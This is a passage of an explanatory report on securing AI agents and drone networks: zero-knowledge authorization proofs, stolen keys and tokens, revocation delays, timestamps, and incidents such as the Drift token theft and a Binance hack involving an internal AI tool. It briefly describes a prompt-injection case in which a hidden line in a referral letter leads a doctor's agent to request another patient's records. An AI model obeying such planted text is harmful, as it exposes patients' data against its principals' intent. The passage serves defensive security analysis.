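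Flanagan's privacy objection also applies to the hospital, because the records system may be able to confirm that the request is allowed without learning the doctor's name or department.

### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data that make it true. The agent would prove that a particular request satisfies the policy while keeping details such as the doctor's department private.

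In their prototype, the agent first writes a plan of what it wants to do. It then produces a proof that it knows private values for which three things hold:

agent's identifier = hash(agent's secret + random number)

plan's fingerprint = SHA-256(plan)

policy(private details, plan) = satisfied

The agent sends the proof, the identifier, the fingerprint, a single-use number and a timestamp to a gateway, the software that decides whether to permit the request. If the gateway changed any of the other values before checking the proof, the check would fail. A proof for one plan therefore does not work for another plan or another agent. The gateway also rejects any single-use number it has already received.

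Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, the prototype took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the data, 352 to generate a proof and 309 to verify it. The proof was 805 bytes long. At that speed, an agent that proved 100 requests separately would spend about 72 seconds on proofs. These timings include starting the programs, which a working service would not do for each request. A more complicated policy, though, would take longer to prove. Proving one plan for the whole task would save time, but the gateway would then have to trust the agent to follow the plan.

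The prototype covers only part of the full design.

| What the design is meant to establish | What the prototype does |
|---|---|
| Which agent made the request | Proves it |
| What the agent asked to do | Proves it for the plan as a whole, not for each action and resource |
| Whether the request satisfies the policy | Proves it for one fixed policy |
| Which version of the policy applied | Does not include the version in the proof |
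| Whether the circumstances were right, such as the level of risk | Not implemented |
| Whether the request is new | Leaves this to the gateway |
| Whether the agent then did what it had asked to do | Outside what the proof can show |

No outside expert has audited the prototype's cryptography, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe their tests as checks on individual properties, not a full security evaluation. They have not tried the prototype with a chain of agents, where each agent would also have to prove that it had stayed within the authority passed to it.

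The proof would not stop prompt injection either. Suppose a line hidden in a referral letter leads the doctor's agent to request a different patient's results. If the doctor may see both patients' records, the request satisfies the policy, so the agent can produce a valid proof. Likewise, in Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's model, a proof covers the request the agent committed to but not the reasoning behind it.

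Even after the gateway approves a plan, the software that runs the agent could carry out a different one, and the proof would still be valid. Circumstances could also change after the check, for example if the doctor's access ends a minute later. To guard against both problems, the hospital would need evidence from the moment the agent acts, such as a report from secure hardware or a verifiable receipt for what the software did.

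## What a stolen key allows and how it is withdrawn

A prompt injection attacker has to work through the agent, which keeps its own credentials. Someone who steals a key or token can use it from another computer without fooling the agent, and it will pass the usual checks. To stop the thief, the owner has to notice the theft, and everyone who accepts the key or token has to stop accepting it.

### Whom the thief can impersonate

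| Stolen item | Whom the thief can impersonate | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's shared command key | Any ground station or other device that has the key | The operator, who must replace the key on every device |
| Supplier's signing key | That supplier, in signed messages | The supplier, the authority that issued its certificate, and every other supplier |
| Authorization server's key | Every supplier in the network | The server's host and every supplier |
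| Remote ID registry's key | The registry, and any number of invented drones | The authority above the registry, and everyone who receives broadcasts |
| Agent's access token | The agent, at one service, until the token expires | The token's issuer, and the service if it checks for revocation |
| User's signing key | The user, wherever a signed instruction counts | The user, whoever vouches for the key, and the services that accept it |

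The drone's key may be the easiest of these to steal. The autopilot keeps it in a file on the memory card, and according to PX4, anyone who has the card can read it. Someone who finds a crashed delivery drone could take the key from it. If the company uses one key for its whole fleet, the thief could send commands to the other drones.

Replacing that key is slow. Under an earlier edition of PX4's instructions, drones accepted a new key only over a USB cable. At ten minutes per drone, one person would need about 33 hours to update a fleet of 200. PX4 now also accepts a key change in a message signed with the current key. But the thief has that key too, and could use it to install a different one on a parked drone and lock the company out. The thief may also be listening to unencrypted radio links, so after a theft the company needs a cable or an encrypted connection to send its new key safely.

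A thief with a supplier's signing key can sign false flight plans in the supplier's name. Other suppliers would still require an access token, so the thief would also need the credential that the supplier uses to get tokens. A supplier that keeps the key and the credential in separate systems is safer from a single break-in.

The authorization server's key is more dangerous to lose because a thief could use it to produce tokens with any supplier's name and any permission. Suppliers verify tokens without contacting the server, so its logs would show nothing unusual. To withdraw the stolen key, the host has to create a new key, and every supplier has to stop accepting the old one. This also invalidates genuine tokens signed with the old key, so every supplier has to get new tokens at about the same time.

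A thief who stole a Remote ID registry's key could endorse drones that were never registered. According to Wiethuechter and colleagues, receivers start with a stored set of well-known keys, such as those of national registries, and add others from broadcasts and online lookups. A park ranger's phone with no coverage can't check whether a registry's key is still valid, so it would accept the drones the thief endorsed until the registry's own endorsement expired. The registry would also have to endorse its genuine drones again with a new key, and their owners would have to load the new endorsements. If someone steals only one drone's Remote ID key, that drone needs a new identifier as well as a new key.

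An agent's token has limits that someone else set, whereas a user's signing key can create new permissions. A thief who stole a finance director's token for payments of up to $500 could make only those payments, but with the director's signing key the thief could sign a permission for $50,000. The Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP) is a proposed system in which people sign limited grants of authority for agents. Its July 2026 draft (Haberkamp, 2026) requires every token issued under a stolen user key to be revoked immediately. HDP, the signed record of a person's request and later hand-offs, has no equivalent procedure. Dalugoda treats theft of the issuer's key as an operational problem outside the protocol.

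### How others find out

Expiry is the simplest protection because it works even if nobody notices the theft, and a service needs only a clock to check it. To withdraw a certificate or token before it expires, the authority that issued it has to tell everyone who might accept it that it is no longer valid.

A certificate authority can publish a revocation list, a signed list of certificates it has withdrawn. Other parties can download the list and use it offline, but they won't know about certificates added since they downloaded it. In an online check, a service instead asks the authority about a particular certificate or token. The answer is more current, but each check takes time, needs a connection, and may show the authority which parties are dealing with each other.

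The authority can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. This is fast, and services don't have to check repeatedly. However, a service that was offline may not detect that it missed a notice, so it still needs a revocation list or an online check as a backup.

In *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, Schrock (2026) argues that engineers are defining signed authorizations for agents faster than ways to retract them. Schrock proposes a signed statement, which anyone can verify offline, that a particular authorization is no longer valid. A person or another agent could bring it to a service that can't reach the issuer. But a service that has received no such statement can't conclude that the authorization is still valid.

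### The FAA's time limits

The FAA's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2026) sets time limits for revoking certificates that the FAA's own authorities issue to servers, software and devices, including aircraft and ground systems. Drone suppliers may use a different authority, but the limits show what an aviation regulator considers acceptable.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Owner requests revocation | As soon as the need is clear, with no grace period |
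| Authority processes the request | 24 hours |
| Authority issues an emergency list after a key theft | Immediately if possible, and within 18 hours |
| Authority publishes the list | 4 hours after creating it |
| Other parties look for a new list | Every 24 hours |

If the last three steps each took as long as the policy allows, another party might accept the stolen key for almost two days:

18 + 4 + 24 = 46 hours

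A 46-hour delay may be tolerable for a certificate on an office server. But a delivery flight may last only minutes, so a thief could file many false flight plans in that time. The policy provides for online checks, which could shorten the delay, but each party decides how to check.

The owner can authenticate a revocation request with the stolen key, which lets them act quickly without other proof of identity. A thief could make the same request, but it would end the thief's access as well as the owner's. The authority can't suspend a certificate while it investigates, so a supplier that raised a false alarm would need a new certificate.

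A supplier whose key was stolen needs a new key quickly, because its customers depend on it to exchange flight plans. Removing a supplier from the network is a separate measure, which may be necessary if the supplier breaks the rules. In December 2023, the FAA wanted both the authorization server's host and itself to have this power, but listed it as a requirement still to be met.

A removed supplier could keep using the tokens it already had, which can last up to an hour under the ASTM interface. The host could stop issuing new tokens immediately, but other suppliers would accept the old ones until they expired unless someone told them not to.

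### 750 calls or 1,500

Suppose a thief copies an agent's access token when it has 50 minutes left. The agent normally makes 30 calls a minute to a company's records system, and the thief does the same to avoid attention. The company notices after 20 minutes and takes another 5 to revoke the token. The number of calls the thief can make is:

calls = 30 × smaller of (time left, detection time + revocation time)

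The thief gets 30 × 25 = 750 calls with revocation and 30 × 50 = 1,500 without it. The table shows what happens if the company improves one part of its response.

| Situation | Calls by the thief |
|---|---|
| No revocation | 1,500 |
| Detection in 20 minutes, revocation in 5 | 750 |
| Detection in 20 minutes, revocation in 5 seconds | About 600 |
| Detection in 10 minutes, revocation in 5 | 450 |
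| Token with only 10 minutes left | 300 |

Near-instant revocation prevents about 150 calls, while halving the detection time prevents 300. If the token has only 10 minutes left, it expires before anyone notices the theft, so revocation makes no difference.

These figures apply only if the records system receives notice of the revocation. If it checks only the token's signature and expiry time, as drone suppliers can, it will accept all 1,500 calls.

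### Short-lived tokens or frequent checks

HDP and IPP handle this problem in opposite ways. HDP has no revocation service, but its tokens expire after 24 hours by default and work only in the session they were issued for. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. This comparison applies only to HDP's original version, because the October 2026 revision no longer uses tokens to control access.

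Under IPP, agents ask a revocation registry whether a token is still valid. Dalugoda describes this as a check before every action, but the July draft allows an agent to rely on an answer for a set interval, 5 seconds by default. Haberkamp recommends an immediate check before high-stakes actions, such as large payments, deleting data or contacting people outside the company.

At 30 calls a minute, a thief who stole a new 24-hour HDP token could make up to 43,200 calls if the session lasted that long. A five-minute token would allow 150. With IPP, the thief in the earlier example would get about 750 calls, plus two or three more because of the 5-second interval. The five-minute token allows fewer calls because it expires whether or not anyone notices the theft. If the company had an alarm that detected thefts within a minute and revoked the token at once, IPP would allow fewer calls than the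 five-minute token.

IPP's checks also create a lot of traffic. If 1,000 agents each checked the registry every 5 seconds, they would send it 200 requests a second, or about 17 million a day. HDP doesn't require these requests, although very short token lifetimes would mean asking the issuer for new tokens more often.

When someone revokes an IPP token, the registry must also revoke every token that agents derived from it. This is useful when an orchestrating agent has already passed work to several sub-agents. But the registry then needs information about which tokens came from which, and that conflicts with another of Haberkamp's aims, to keep the registry from building a map of all active tokens.

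It also matters who checks whether a token has been revoked. A genuine agent will check its own token with the registry, but a thief's software can skip that step. IPP requires an agent at another company to check for revocation before it accepts a token, which would stop a thief.

### When the thief can renew the token

Short lifetimes help only if the thief can't get another token. Many OAuth systems issue a refresh token alongside the access token, so that software can get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. If the thief in the earlier example had also stolen the refresh token, they could keep renewing the access token past the 50-minute limit and make 43,200 calls in a day.

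If a thief has the refresh token, revoking only the access token would not help, because the thief could request a replacement immediately. The company has to revoke the refresh token first, then deal with any access tokens that are still valid. A drone supplier has the same problem if someone steals the private key or password it uses at the authorization server. Cutting token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes would only make the thief request tokens more often.

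This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, had OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use to store sales records. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository and later into Drift's cloud systems, where they stole the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. The requests carried valid tokens issued to an app the customers had approved.

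On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens, twelve days after the attackers' first known use of them. By then the attackers had searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those passwords and keys, so each company had to find and replace its own. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

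### Whose authority did Binance's AI tool have?

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the wallet systems.

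Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, reported early findings that an engineer's compromised laptop may have given the attackers access to a service that could submit withdrawals. The company had found no evidence that any of the private keys that control the money in its wallets had leaked. If these findings are right, Binance's own systems approved the withdrawals, and replacing the keys would not have cut off the attackers' access.

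The unauthorized withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, averaging more than $26 million a minute. Binance then suspended withdrawals and revoked the affected address's authorization. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the company also rebuilt systems and revoked credentials and tokens linked to the affected engineers.

That last step suggests that the engineers' access was part of the attack route, but it does not show whose permissions the AI tool had. Withdrawing an engineer's credentials might have been enough to stop the tool if it acted with that engineer's permissions, but if it had its own account, Binance would have had to withdraw that account's access as well. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* stresses the danger of workplace AI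 tools, whichever kind of account they use.

### When nobody can check

Revocation lists and online checks sometimes fail. The FAA's policy calls for certificate status services to be available at least 99% of the time, which allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year. When a service is down, the FAA leaves each party to decide whether to rely on a certificate, based on the risk and the consequences of being wrong.

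Under IPP's stricter rule, an agent that can't reach the registry must not act unless its token includes an offline grace period that has not run out. With no grace period, if the registry were down for 88 hours a year, every agent that depended on it would stop for that time. With a ten-minute grace period, a thief who could block a service's connection to the registry might get another 300 calls at the rate in the earlier example. An attacker can therefore block access to the registry either to shut down agents that stop without it or to keep using a stolen token with services that continue without it.

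Because a drone in flight can't simply stop, its operator chooses a lost-link procedure before takeoff, which the drone follows if it loses contact with the ground station. It might hover for a while, return to its starting point or land. The drone needs no new instructions because the procedure is already stored on board.

A drone that cannot check revocation has a slightly different problem from one that has lost its link, because it may still receive commands with valid signatures. MAVLink signing has no revocation check, so a drone will accept the shared key until someone replaces it. If drones did check certificates, a lost-link procedure would be a reasonable model for what to do when they could not complete the check. The drone could finish the route it had stored before takeoff but refuse a new destination. If it has to land, it should probably return to a stored location rather than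 land at one given in the latest command, since a thief could use that command to collect the drone.

Agents could have similar procedures, although this is an inference from drone practice. Suppose an agent is moving an employee's flight to another day, and the registry becomes unreachable after it has canceled the old booking but before it has made the new one. Stopping there could leave the employee without a ticket. The company could decide in advance that the agent may finish a booking it has started, if the price is below a set limit, but may not start another. It might also let the agent read a calendar during a short outage but make it wait before paying an invoice.

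### Signatures from before the theft

Suppose a survey drone and a delivery drone collide on November 20. On December 1, the survey drone's supplier discovers that someone has stolen its signing key. The delivery drone's supplier has a flight plan signed with that key and dated November 20. The date proves little, because whoever signs a plan also writes its date. A thief could have signed a false plan on November 30 and backdated it.

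The theft also means that the survey supplier could blame the thief for a plan it sent itself, so the signature no longer provides the non-repudiation that NASA wanted. A signed receipt from the delivery supplier would not settle the dispute either, because that supplier chose the date on the receipt and has its own interest in the outcome.

An independent timestamp would help. When the survey supplier sends the plan, it could also send a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns:

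timestamp = Sign(authority's private key, hash of the signed plan + current time)

If the authority's timestamp is from November 20 and the theft happened later, the thief could not have made the signature. The authority can issue the timestamp without seeing the plan.

The FAA applies this idea to aircraft software. Where companies use a timestamp service, a program that verifies signed aircraft software must reject any package without a timestamp from a recognized authority. It must also reject a timestamp that is later than the time of the check.

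A timestamp can show whether a signature predates a key's theft only if investigators know when the theft happened. Binance's attackers had access to engineers' computers for months, which would leave all signatures from that period in doubt. When someone steals a key used to authorize certificates, the FAA's policy requires the issuing authority to review every certificate issued with that key since the suspected date of the theft, and either revoke it or verify that it was issued properly.

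Agent records have the same weakness. In IPP, each agent writes the time in its own entries, so someone with the agent's key could add backdated entries. HDP's original version is more exposed because one issuer key signs the person's request and every hand-off. A thief with that key could invent the whole history, including an instruction the person never gave. An independent timestamp on each genuine record would limit this, since the thief could not get one for a past date.

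### When the algorithm itself fails

Replacing a stolen key works only if a new key of the same kind is safe. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years but will now do so in the first half of 2027.

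Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in a post that the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed this, but companies can use his advice to list the systems to examine.

Most of the public-key systems described so far would be on that list. Drone suppliers' access tokens use RSA, while DRIP, HDP and IPP use elliptic curves. MAVLink signing would not be on it, because its shared key and hash function don't depend on the mathematics that Prince warned about.

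If a weakness let attackers work out private keys from public ones, they would not need to steal the keys. Revocation would not help, because they could work out the replacement keys too. They could also forge revocation lists if authorities sign them with the same algorithm. Old timestamps would become unreliable unless someone had already renewed them with a stronger method. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said that the weaknesses allow any of this.

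Some systems would be much easier to change than others. An access token's header specifies its algorithm, and a drone network has a limited number of suppliers, so the suppliers could agree on a new algorithm and update their servers. HDP and IPP would need new specifications. IPP's draft requires Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method, for every signature.

Remote ID is harder because its messages are so short. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes. DRIP has room for 201 bytes of signed data, and even the longest authentication message that ASTM's format allows would have room for only 362:

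16 × 23 − 6 = 362 bytes

DRIP's identifiers include a code for the algorithm, so engineers could add a new algorithm, but they would also have to find a smaller signature or change how drones broadcast signatures.

The replacement may not be permanent either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Anthropic said that the method did not break either standard in practice, but that the company had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. A company that updates its systems now should therefore make sure it can change the algorithm again.

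On December 2, the US National Security Agency advised the owners of sensitive government systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernize their certificate systems and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. Drone delivery companies, which the advice did not address, would face similar work. They may be able to update some aircraft over the internet, while others need a technician with a cable. Some older Remote ID modules may need replacing. New software also has to fit on the drone's flight computer, and older computers have limited memory.

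The manufacturer has to install the new verification method before attackers can forge the old signature. Many devices accept new software only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. If attackers could forge that signature, they could send the drones their own software, and the drones would accept it as the manufacturer's repair.
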